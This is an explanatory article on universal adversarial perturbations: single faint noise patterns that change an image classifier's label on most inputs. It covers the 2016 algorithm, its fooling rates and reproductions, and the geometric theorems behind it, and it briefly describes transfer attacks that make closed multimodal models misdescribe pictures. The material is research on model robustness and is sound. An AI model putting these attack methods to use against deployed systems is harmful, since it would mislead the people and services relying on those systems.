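# Universal adversarial perturbations: single patterns that fool a classifier on most inputs

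## What a universal perturbation is, and what was known before 2016

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern that changes a classifier's output on most of the inputs it is added to. In image recognition, the best-known case, the pattern is a faint layer of coloured noise, and the same layer works on a photograph of a dog, a teapot or a harbour. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first demonstrated such patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), using networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories. Other researchers later found them for sound, video and text.

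Research on universal perturbations is a branch of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Most of its tools come from work between 2013 and 2016 on altering one image at a time.

### Images, labels and boundaries

A classifier receives a digital photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The list is therefore a vector $x$ of $d = 150{,}528$ numbers, or a single point in $d$-dimensional space.

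The classifier is a function on that space. A neural network turns $x$ into one score per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_c(x)$, and its label is the class with the highest score:

$$k(x) = \arg\max_j f_j(x).$$

For the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, $c$ is 1,000. The classifier divides the input space into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted label changes, and the top two logits are tied there. With two inputs instead of 150,528, one could draw the boundary as a curve on paper.

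A perturbation is another vector with the same number of entries, which the attacker adds to the image entry by entry. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm $\|v\|_2$ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry, so it doesn't depend on how many entries changed. If every value of the image increases by 1, the maximum norm of the change is 1, while its Euclidean norm is about 388.

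A size limit, ε, caps the norm of the perturbation. The usual limit for universal perturbations is 10 in the maximum norm, which lets every red, green and blue value in the image change by up to 10 at once, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 110 to 130. Papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 10/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a Euclidean limit of 2,000. The average image in their test set has a maximum norm of about 250 and a Euclidean norm of about 50,000, so each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm. The two limits are not interchangeable, because a Euclidean limit of 2,000, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, allows each value to change by only about 5.

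A change of 10 out of 255 is hard to notice in casual viewing. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to limits of 16 or less because people notice such changes only as slight noise, if at all. That is roughly right, but changes this small can still affect people's judgements. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of one picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. With limits from 2 to 16, people leaned slightly but reliably towards the copy that a network also rated as more cat-like. The common term in the literature, "quasi-imperceptible", is therefore more accurate than "invisible". Attacks on current systems often allow changes slightly larger than 10. *Frequency-Domain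 Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), for example, uses 16 against 15 models that take both pictures and text.

### Adversarial examples, 2013 to 2016

People had been evading simple classifiers for years before 2013. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early examples to 1988, and examples against the linear models in spam filters to 2004. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that surprisingly small changes to an image could mislead a deep network. They picked an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. They succeeded on every sample they tried, with networks for both handwritten digits and photographs.

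Their comparison with random noise showed that the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a reason why small perturbations can fool a classifier. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$, a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top \eta$. When every entry of $\eta$ has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of weights and $m$ is their average magnitude. With random signs, the changes would mostly cancel. The maximum norm of $\eta$ is ε however large $n$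 is, so in an image with 150,528 values, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score.

They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Its gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. With ε at a quarter of the pixel range, one step made a digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

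The same paper comes close to the idea of a universal perturbation. Its summary notes that because direction matters most, perturbations "generalize across different clean examples". For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the worst perturbation is the same pattern of signs for every image, except that all the signs are reversed between 3s and 7s. At the same ε, this perturbation raised the classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%. But any single fixed version pushes all images toward the same class, so it can fool the classifier on only one of the two digits. The example also left open whether one pattern could work for a deep network with a thousand classes.

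Perturbations computed on one network can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, then tested them on one with layers of 100 units. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, while Gaussian noise of larger average size caused no errors. Transfer was uneven, since the larger network misclassified only 6.6% of the digits computed on the smaller one.

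Adversarial perturbations transferred between networks well enough for practical attacks. An attack is white-box if the attacker can see the target network's weights and gradients, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker can compute a perturbation on a surrogate network, one whose weights are available, and hope that it also fools the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google and trained a simple surrogate on the outputs. Inputs altered to mislead the surrogate also misled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

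NIST defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge that includes the training data. For universal perturbations, it is useful to distinguish access to a network's weights from access to its training data, since an attacker may well have downloaded the weights without having any of the training images.

Adversarial changes computed for a single picture still transfer between models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) compute such a change on openly available image encoders. Closed commercial models, whose weights they cannot see, then describe the picture as if it showed something else.

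### Computing a perturbation for one image

*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to pose the problem of finding an adversarial perturbation. One is to look for the smallest change that alters the label, and the other is to fix a size limit and disrupt the classifier as much as possible within it. Methods for universal perturbations use ideas from both.

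The smallest change is the minimal perturbation,

$$r(x) = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x+r) \neq k(x).$$

The perturbation $r(x)$ runs from $x$ to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and it meets the boundary at a right angle where the boundary is smooth, just as the shortest walk from a house to a straight road meets the road at a right angle. If the path met the boundary at a slant, moving its end point slightly along the boundary would shorten it. The direction of $r(x)$ therefore shows which way the boundary faces near that image, which makes $r(x)$ useful beyond the attack itself.

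When the boundary is flat there is a formula. For two classes separated by $f(x) = w^\top x + b = 0$,

$$r(x) = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and the point $(3, 4)$. Then $f(x) = 20$ and $\|w\|_2^2 = 25$, so $r = (-2.4, -3.2)$, a step of length 4 that ends at $(0.6, 0.8)$, on the line $f(x) = 0$.

A deep network's boundary is curved, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the formula for a flat boundary repeatedly. The algorithm first replaces each logit with its linear approximation at the current point. It then estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the original class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. It steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the process from the new point until the label changes. Because the steps tend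 to land on the boundary itself, the algorithm lengthens the total change by 2% to move the image across. The procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, but the changes it found averaged only 0.27% of the image's Euclidean norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet, two ImageNet classifiers of the time.

The other approach starts from the size limit and climbs the loss. Kurakin and colleagues took the fast gradient sign method and repeated it in small steps:

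$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each round computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the permitted set. For the maximum norm, Π clips each pixel value, so if the original value was 120 and the limit is 10, a value of 131 goes back to 130. For a Euclidean limit, Π would instead shrink the whole perturbation to length ε. They used α = 1 and, for a limit of 10, about a dozen rounds. Many of the resulting images still misled the network after being printed on an office printer and photographed with a phone.

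This is projected gradient ascent on the loss, usually called PGD because it is equivalent to projected gradient descent on the negative loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack and the basis of adversarial training, which trains a network on such perturbed inputs. For each of several small images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the limit, and the final losses were close together. That suggests the method seldom misses a much better perturbation that gradients could have found, though it can't rule one out.

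### One pattern for most images

Everything so far produces a per-image perturbation, computed for one particular input. A universal perturbation is a single vector $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The first limits the size of $v$, measured by the Euclidean norm ($p = 2$) or the maximum norm ($p = \infty$). In the second, μ is the distribution of images, such as natural photographs, and δ is the share on which the pattern may fail. With δ = 0.2, adding $v$ must change the label of at least 80% of images. Nobody can test all natural photographs, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the probability on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used to compute $v$.

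The definition doesn't require $v$ to be the smallest such pattern or the only one, and it doesn't involve the correct label.

A universal perturbation reduces the work an attacker has to do at the time of attack. A per-image attack requires a new computation for every picture, so the attacker needs the picture itself, a network to differentiate (the target or a surrogate) and time to run the computation. DeepFool took about half a second per photograph on CaffeNet with a GTX 750 Ti graphics card, or about seven hours for 50,000 photographs. With a universal perturbation, the attacker can compute $v$ in advance, without knowing what the camera will show, and then only has to add it to each image.

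Universal perturbations are larger than those tailored to a single image. A Euclidean limit of 2,000 is about 4% of a typical image's norm, roughly fifteen to twenty times the average change DeepFool needed when it tailored the change to each image.

### Measuring success

The probability in the definition, estimated on a test set, is the fooling rate: the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds $v$, whether or not the first label was right. It is easy to confuse with the loss of accuracy. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and adding $v$ has this effect:

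| Before the attack | Label stays the same | Changes to the correct label | Changes to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 correct | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The label changes on 60 + 2 + 10 = 72 images, so the fooling rate is 72%. Twenty images keep their correct label and 2 gain one by luck, so accuracy falls from 80% to 22%, a loss of 58 points. For the same attack, someone who counted only the 80 images classified correctly at the start would report 60 out of 80, or 75%.

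The gap matters most for weak classifiers, and the early ones were weak by current standards. CaffeNet mislabelled 42.6% of unperturbed ImageNet test images, so a fooling rate for that network includes many images whose label changed from one wrong class to another.

The targeted fooling rate is the share of inputs that $v$ moves to one label chosen in advance. If the attacker chose "sea lion" and 45 of the 100 images ended up with that label, the rate would be 45%, regardless of how the classifier labeled the other 55. Zhang and colleagues' formula also counts images that had the target label from the start, but with a thousand classes of equal size, this adds only about a tenth of a percentage point.

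## The first universal perturbations, 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the first universal perturbations from per-image ones. Their earlier DeepFool method finds a small change that moves a single image across the nearest decision boundary. The 2016 algorithm goes through a collection of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm computes the additional change needed and adds it to the pattern. It isn't obvious that this should work, since a change computed for one image could easily undo the progress on another.

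### The algorithm step by step

The attacker supplies a set of images $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_m\}$, the classifier $k$ with its weights, a size limit ε in some norm, and a target fooling rate $1-\delta$.

1. Set $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and compare the labels of $x_i$ and $x_i + v$. If they differ, $v$ already fools this image, so leave $v$ alone and go on to the next one.
3. If they agree, find the shortest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that changes the label.
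4. Add the push to $v$ and project the sum back to the size limit.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on $X$. Stop if it exceeds the target. Otherwise return to the first image, keeping the current $v$.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x_i + v + r) \neq k(x_i), \qquad v \leftarrow \Pi(v + \Delta v_i).$$

The search in step 3 starts from the image with the current pattern already added, so the push only has to cover the remaining distance. DeepFool finds this push, but only approximates the shortest one. A setting in the published code controls how many rival classes DeepFool considers. Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reran the experiment and found that the running time depended heavily on this setting. They lacked the resources to check all 1,000 classes.

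Step 3 minimises the Euclidean length of the update even when the limit on $v$ is in the maximum norm. The projection Π then clips the entries of $v$, and if it clips enough of them, the classifier may still give the image used to compute the update its original label.

Each pass needs at most one DeepFool run per image. DeepFool took about half a second per image on CaffeNet, so a pass over 10,000 images would take up to 85 minutes. Later passes tend to be faster, because the algorithm skips images on which $v$ already fools the classifier.

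### A toy example

A simple example uses a classifier that labels points in the plane by the sign of their first coordinate, so the decision boundary is the vertical axis. The set $X$ contains two positive points, A = (1, 2) and B = (2, −1), and one negative point, C = (−1, 0). The size limit is 2.5, and each push overshoots the boundary by 0.02. DeepFool instead multiplies the push by 1.02, but a fixed amount keeps the arithmetic simple. The shortest way to the boundary is always horizontal, so the second coordinate of $v$ stays at zero.

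In the order C, A, B, the first pass goes like this:

| Point | First coordinate under the current $v$ | Push | New $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1 | +1.02 | (1.02, 0) |
| A | 1 + 1.02 = 2.02 | −2.04 | (−1.02, 0) |
| B | 2 − 1.02 = 0.98 | −1.00 | (−2.02, 0) |

The final $v$ moves A to −1.02 and B to −0.02, so both change sign. It moves C to −3.02, further into its own side, so the pattern fools the classifier on two of the three points.

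The order A, B, C gives a different result:

| Point | First coordinate under the current $v$ | Push | New $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.02 | (−1.02, 0) |
| B | 2 − 1.02 = 0.98 | −1.00 | (−2.02, 0) |
| C | −1 − 2.02 = −3.02 | +3.04 | (1.02, 0) |

This pattern fools only C. On the second pass, A needs a push of −2.04, which takes $v$ back to (−1.02, 0), and the same updates then repeat. With a target of 60%, the algorithm stops after one pass in the first order and never stops in the second. In the second order, $v$ meets the target just after the algorithm visits B on each pass, but the algorithm measures the fooling rate only at the end of a pass and doesn't save the best $v$.

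Reshuffling the points before each pass would soon produce an order that works, because three of the six possible orders end with two points fooled, whichever $v$ the previous pass left behind. Kühne and Tödtli's version reshuffles the images after every pass and stops after a maximum number of passes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, also has a maximum. The algorithm is still used with such safeguards. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) applies it to networks that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, and caps the number of updates for each sample.

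In the example above, $v$ never exceeded the size limit. With a limit of 1.5 and the order C, A, B, the last push would take $v$ to −2.02 and the projection would return it to −1.5. B would then be at 0.5, still positive, and the pattern would fool only A.

No single vector can fool the classifier on all three points, whatever the order or limit. The classifier's output changes sign for B only if the first coordinate of $v$ is below −2, and for C only if it is above 1. The 3s and 7s of Goodfellow and colleagues had the same problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, note that an attacker who may add either $v$ or $-v$ to each point can fool a two-class linear classifier on all of them. In the toy example, (−2.02, 0) fools the classifier on A and B, and its negative fools it on C.

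This particular obstacle disappears with a thousand classes, because a single vector could in principle push images from hundreds of classes into the region of one other class. Only images that the classifier already assigned to that class would keep their label.

### What the algorithm doesn't promise

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the outer loop, which makes repeated passes over $X$, is not guaranteed to converge. It doesn't converge in the second toy run, for example. In practice, someone has to decide when to stop it.

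Nor does the algorithm look for the smallest universal perturbation, since the definition doesn't ask for it.

The method could use better steps and still be greedy. The shortest push for one image is computed without regard to the other images, and it may point against most of what $v$ has accumulated, as the pushes for A and C do. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a variant by Dai and Shu, who pick a push that points in a similar direction to the previous one, even if it isn't the shortest. This sped up convergence and raised the fooling rate by 9%.

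### Fooling rates on ImageNet

In the main experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed $v$ from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They did this separately for six networks and for both norms, with the limits of 10 and 2,000. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

| Network | Maximum norm 10, images used for $v$ | Maximum norm 10, new images | Euclidean norm 2,000, images used for $v$ | Euclidean norm 2,000, new images |
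|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1 | 93.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| VGG-F | 93.8 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 88.5 |

The patterns work almost as well on new images as on the ones used to compute them. The largest gap between the two is 2.4 percentage points, for VGG-19 under the Euclidean limit. So $v$ isn't specific to the 10,000 photographs it was computed from. Its size alone doesn't explain the result either, since random vectors of Euclidean length 2,000 change only about 10% of labels on CaffeNet.

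CaffeNet and VGG-F have the highest fooling rates under the maximum-norm limit, but VGG-16 has the highest under the Euclidean limit. Four of the six networks are fooled more often by the Euclidean-limited patterns. This is a little surprising, because a pattern with every entry at 10 or −10 has a Euclidean length of about 3,880, nearly twice the Euclidean limit of 2,000. One possible reason is that a Euclidean limit lets the algorithm concentrate its changes on the pixel values that matter most. Another is that shrinking a vector to the Euclidean limit preserves its direction, unlike clipping each entry.

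The patterns also worked on pictures taken with a phone. The conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shows images of a balloon, a joystick, a flagpole and face powder that the network classifies as Labradors and Chihuahuas once the pattern is added. Perturbed images tend to get one of a few labels like these.

Shafahi and colleagues ran the published code to measure the loss of accuracy, which the 2016 paper doesn't report. They used 5,000 images, ten passes and the same limit of 10. Accuracy on the validation images fell from 69.7% to 40.7% on Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, and from 70.9% to 36.0% on VGG-16. Nearly all the images that the network still classified correctly must have kept their label, so the fooling rates in these runs can't have been much above 60% and 64%. These rates are well below the 2016 figures, though the runs used half as many images. On a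 network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the same algorithm cut accuracy from 95.2% to 20.0% with a limit of 8.

### Attempts to reproduce the rates

Others have since run the algorithm with the full 10,000 images and the limit of 10, and their results vary a lot. Kühne and Tödtli used publicly available weights, because the 2016 paper doesn't specify the weights, and made 20 passes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, ran it as a baseline for a newer method, and also with only 500 images. All the rates below are percentages for validation images.

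| Network | 2016, 10,000 images | 2020 rerun, 10,000 images | 2025 rerun, 10,000 images | 2025 rerun, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 82 | 55.0 | 15.9 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 59 | 75.4 | 26.7 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 54 | 74.8 | 26.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 73 | 57.4 | 18.0 |

The 2020 rerun also reached 90% on VGG-F, close to the original 93.7%. The two reruns otherwise differ in which networks were hard to fool, with GoogLeNet the easiest of these four in 2020 and the hardest in 2025.

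Kühne and Tödtli attribute their shortfall to configuration details. They had to work out several settings that the 2016 paper didn't document, though their patterns looked like the originals, with the same fine green and magenta lines. The original runs also stopped when they reached a target fooling rate, not after a fixed number of passes. Kühne and Tödtli's pseudocode rescales the whole vector to bring it within the limit, whereas the 2016 algorithm clips individual entries. Under a maximum-norm limit, rescaling shrinks the pattern much more than clipping does, because one large entry causes all the others to be reduced. If their code followed the pseudocode, this could explain part of the difference.

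The central finding still holds, since even in the lowest of the 10,000-image results, the perturbation changes the label of more than half of new images. But the exact percentages from 2016 depend as much on the settings as on the networks, and they are not upper limits. With the same size limit and 10,000 images, the newer method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues fools 92.9% of validation images on ResNet-152 and 98.4% on VGG-16.

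### How many images it takes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also varied the size of $X$ for GoogLeNet, from 500 images to 4,000. With 500, the pattern fooled more than 30% of the validation images, even though $X$ contained no images from at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

A fooling rate of 30% is still far below 79%. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) estimated from the 2016 results that a rate of around 60% takes about 3,000 images. They also ran the published code with 128 images, which took about ten minutes and fooled the classifier roughly 20% of the time. The 2025 rerun with 500 images did worse than the original, at 15.9% on GoogLeNet.

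This need for many images turned out to come mostly from the algorithm. Khrulkov and Oseledets replaced the boundary pushes with a search for the pattern that most disturbs the output of one of the network's hidden layers, summed over a small batch of images. On VGG-19 they got a fooling rate of 56% from 16 images and about 60% from 64, and more images barely helped. Methods that train the pattern by gradient steps have reached higher rates. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) reports about 90% on AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 from 500 images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that cutting the training set to 100 images made little difference to the methods it tried on ResNet-50.

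It is less clear why the 2016 algorithm needs more images. Its stopping rule is probably part of the reason. A small set is easier to fool, so the algorithm can reach its target and stop with a pattern that works on those few images but not on many others.

### Many patterns for one network

The order of the points affects $v$ on ImageNet, as it did in the toy example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled $X$ in five ways and got five patterns for GoogLeNet. The patterns look related but are far from identical.

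They compared the patterns by their normalised inner product,

$$\frac{v^\top v'}{\|v\|_2\,\|v'\|_2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for two patterns that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. No pair scored above 0.1, which means an angle of at least 84 degrees. Two random patterns of this size would typically score within about 0.003 of zero, so a score near 0.1 would still be far more than chance and would fit the family resemblance that is visible in the pictures.

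The algorithm can produce many different universal perturbations for the same network by reordering the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this when they tried to make VGG-F more resistant by training it further on images perturbed with patterns drawn from a pool of ten.

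## Decision-boundary geometry as the explanation, from 2017

At a Euclidean norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation for CaffeNet fools the network on 85% of validation images, while random noise fools it on only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried three other perturbations at the same norm: one computed for a randomly chosen image, the sum of the per-image perturbations over the whole set, and the average ImageNet image. All three did much worse than the universal perturbation.

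Random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on most images, because only a small part of it points toward the decision boundary. To cross a flat boundary, a perturbation has to cover the distance $\|r(x)\|_2$ in the direction of the minimal perturbation $r(x)$. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length $\rho$ typically has a component of only about $\rho/\sqrt{d}$ in any direction fixed in advance, so noise needs a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,\|r(x)\|_2$. CaffeNet takes color images 227 pixels on a side, so $d = 227 \times 227 \times 3 = 154{,}587$ and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 393. A noise norm of 20,000 therefore implies that a typical image is about 51 from the boundary.

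Noise needs to be 393 times as long as that distance, while the universal perturbation is about 39 times as long. The figure of 39 is rough. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found an average DeepFool perturbation of 64 on AlexNet, a nearly identical network, which would make the ratio 31. DeepFool's own average for CaffeNet gives a ratio of 15 if the image norm is 50,000, and 28 if it is the 27,000 or so that Jetley and colleagues report for images with the mean image subtracted. On any of these estimates, the universal perturbation is many times longer than a per-image perturbation and many times shorter than the noise.

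If the boundary near one image were unrelated to the boundary near another, no single vector could do much better than noise. The gap between 2,000 and 20,000 therefore suggests that the boundary shares some property across images. The first property proposed was its orientation, and the second was its curvature.

### Normals that share a subspace

The minimal perturbation $r(x)$ points along the boundary's normal, the direction the boundary faces near $x$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed $r(x)$ for $n$ validation images, scaled each vector to length 1 and used them as the columns of a matrix:

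$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

They then computed its singular values. A singular value decomposition finds the direction that captures the most of all the columns together, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Each singular value measures how much its direction captures. For a two-class linear classifier, all the normals are parallel, so only one singular value is nonzero. For randomly chosen unit vectors, the values fall slowly.

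On CaffeNet the singular values fell quickly, so most of the normals must lie close to a subspace with far fewer than 154,587 dimensions. To test whether this subspace matters for universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used in the decomposition.

That is almost four times the rate for ordinary noise, but less than half the 85% for the universal perturbation. They attribute the remaining gap to how the vector was chosen, since the 2016 algorithm searches for a good direction and this test drew one at random.

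A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose the boundary were flat and every normal lay entirely within the 100 dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 would then have a typical component of $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along each normal, about four times the distance of 51. It would point away from the nearest boundary for half the images and fall short of it for another tenth or so, so it would cross that boundary for about 40%. The close match with 38% is partly luck, because the calculation ignores that some of each normal lies outside the subspace and that an image can also cross a boundary other than the nearest one.

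A shared subspace also helps explain why a pattern computed from a few thousand photographs works on new ones. A modest sample is enough to find the main directions, and the normals near new images lie mostly along those same directions. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses this idea to attack networks that recover messages from noisy signals, computing a universal direction from the second-moment matrix of the gradients for many inputs.

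### The flat-boundary theorem

In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the argument about normals into a theorem. For simplicity they assume that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, so all lengths in the result are multiples of that distance. The theorem needs two more assumptions:

- There is a subspace of $m$ dimensions that contains nearly all of each normal. The projection of $r(x)$ onto it has a length of at least $1-\eta$ for almost every image, where η is a small allowance.
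- The boundary near each image is flat, or at least no further away than a flat one would be. If $v$ has a component of 1 or more along the normal, in either direction, then adding $v$ or subtracting it changes the label.

Then there is a vector $v$ with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\eta)}$$

such that, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of images, either $x+v$ or $x-v$ gets a different label from $x$. Here $e$ is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

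The conclusion allows the vector to be either added or subtracted because a flat boundary lies on only one side of an image. For the same reason, no single vector could fool the classifier on all three points of the toy example. The theorem is therefore about a universal direction, which is weaker than a universal perturbation.

Suppose $v$ is drawn at random from the vectors of the permitted length in the subspace. For any one image, the component of $v$ along the normal has absolute value at least 1 with probability at least $1-\delta$, by a standard result about random vectors. The share of images fooled, averaged over all choices of $v$, is therefore at least $1-\delta$, so some single $v$ must fool at least that share.

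For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ has the normal $w_i - w_j$, where $w_i$ holds the weights for class $i$. All these differences together span at most 999 dimensions. With $m = 999$, $\eta = 0$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2.718 \times 999}}{0.2} \approx 261.$$

If the normals could point anywhere in the 154,587-dimensional space, the same formula would give a bound of about 3,240, which is about 12 times the bound when they share a subspace.

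But 261 distances is nearly seven times the 39 in the 2016 experiment. Part of the excess comes from a loose constant in the proof. In this many dimensions, the component of a random vector along a normal roughly follows a bell curve, and calculating directly with that curve gives about 125, which is still about three times the experimental figure. The theorem would guarantee 39 only if the normals fit into about 22 dimensions.

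Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues judged the flat model insufficient for a similar reason. They noted that the normals of a deep network typically span more dimensions than there are classes, so its bound would be even higher than the linear classifier's.

A flat boundary could still allow small universal perturbations. The theorem gives only an upper limit, derived using a random vector, and an algorithm that searches the subspace could find a much shorter one. But the bound is too high to explain the 2016 result, and it does not explain why a single sign of $v$ is enough.

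### The curved-boundary theorem

Someone who walks parallel to a straight wall never reaches it. In a round room, someone near the wall who walks sideways in a straight line will reach it, whether they go left or right. In the convention of the 2017 analysis, the round wall has positive curvature because it bends towards the person inside. A wall with negative curvature bends away, so walking sideways takes the person further from it.

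If the decision boundary near an image bends towards the image along some direction $v$, then a long enough step along either $v$ or $-v$ crosses it, even if $v$ is at right angles to the boundary's normal. If the boundary bends this way along the same $v$ for most images, then $v$ is a universal perturbation, whichever way the normals point.

To make this exact, let $z = x + r(x)$ be the nearest boundary point, and let $F$ be the logit of the class on the far side minus the logit of the image's own class. $H_z$ is the Hessian of $F$ at $z$, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the boundary bends. The theorem assumes that, within the radius it considers, adding $v$ changes the label whenever

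$$(v-r)^\top H_z\,(v-r) + \alpha\, r^\top (v-r) \ge 0,$$

where $r$ is short for $r(x)$ and $\alpha = \|\nabla F(z)\|_2/\|r\|_2$.

The paper's statement of this condition uses ≤, but its proof uses ≥, which is the correct sign. If the boundary is flat ($H_z = 0$) and the perturbation is zero ($v = 0$), the left-hand side is $-\alpha\|r\|_2^2$, which is negative. With ≤, the condition would then imply that an unchanged image gets a different label.

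The main assumption is about a subspace of $m$ dimensions. For a direction $v$ drawn at random from it, and for almost every image, the boundary must have a positive curvature of at least κ in the plane that contains $r(x)$ and $v$, except with probability β. Then there is a single vector $v$ with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

that changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images. The logarithm is natural, and lengths are again multiples of the distance to the boundary. This time the conclusion is about one vector with one sign, which is the original definition of a universal perturbation.

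The proof again draws $v$ at random from the vectors of length ρ in the subspace. Where the curvature assumption holds, the left-hand side of the condition, divided by α, is at least

$$\kappa\rho^2 + (1-2\kappa)\,r^\top v + \kappa - 1.$$

The −1 is the distance to the boundary that $v$ has to cover. The term $\kappa\rho^2$ is the contribution of curvature, which is positive for every image and grows with the square of the length of $v$. The sign of the term with $r^\top v$ depends on whether $v$ points towards the nearest boundary or away from it. The term is usually small, because a random vector in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given normal. Except with probability δ, it subtracts at most $\rho\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/m}$. The label therefore changes once $\kappa\rho^2$ exceeds 1 plus that amount, and solving the quadratic equation for ρ gives the bound. As before, if random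 vectors do this well on average, some vector must do at least as well.

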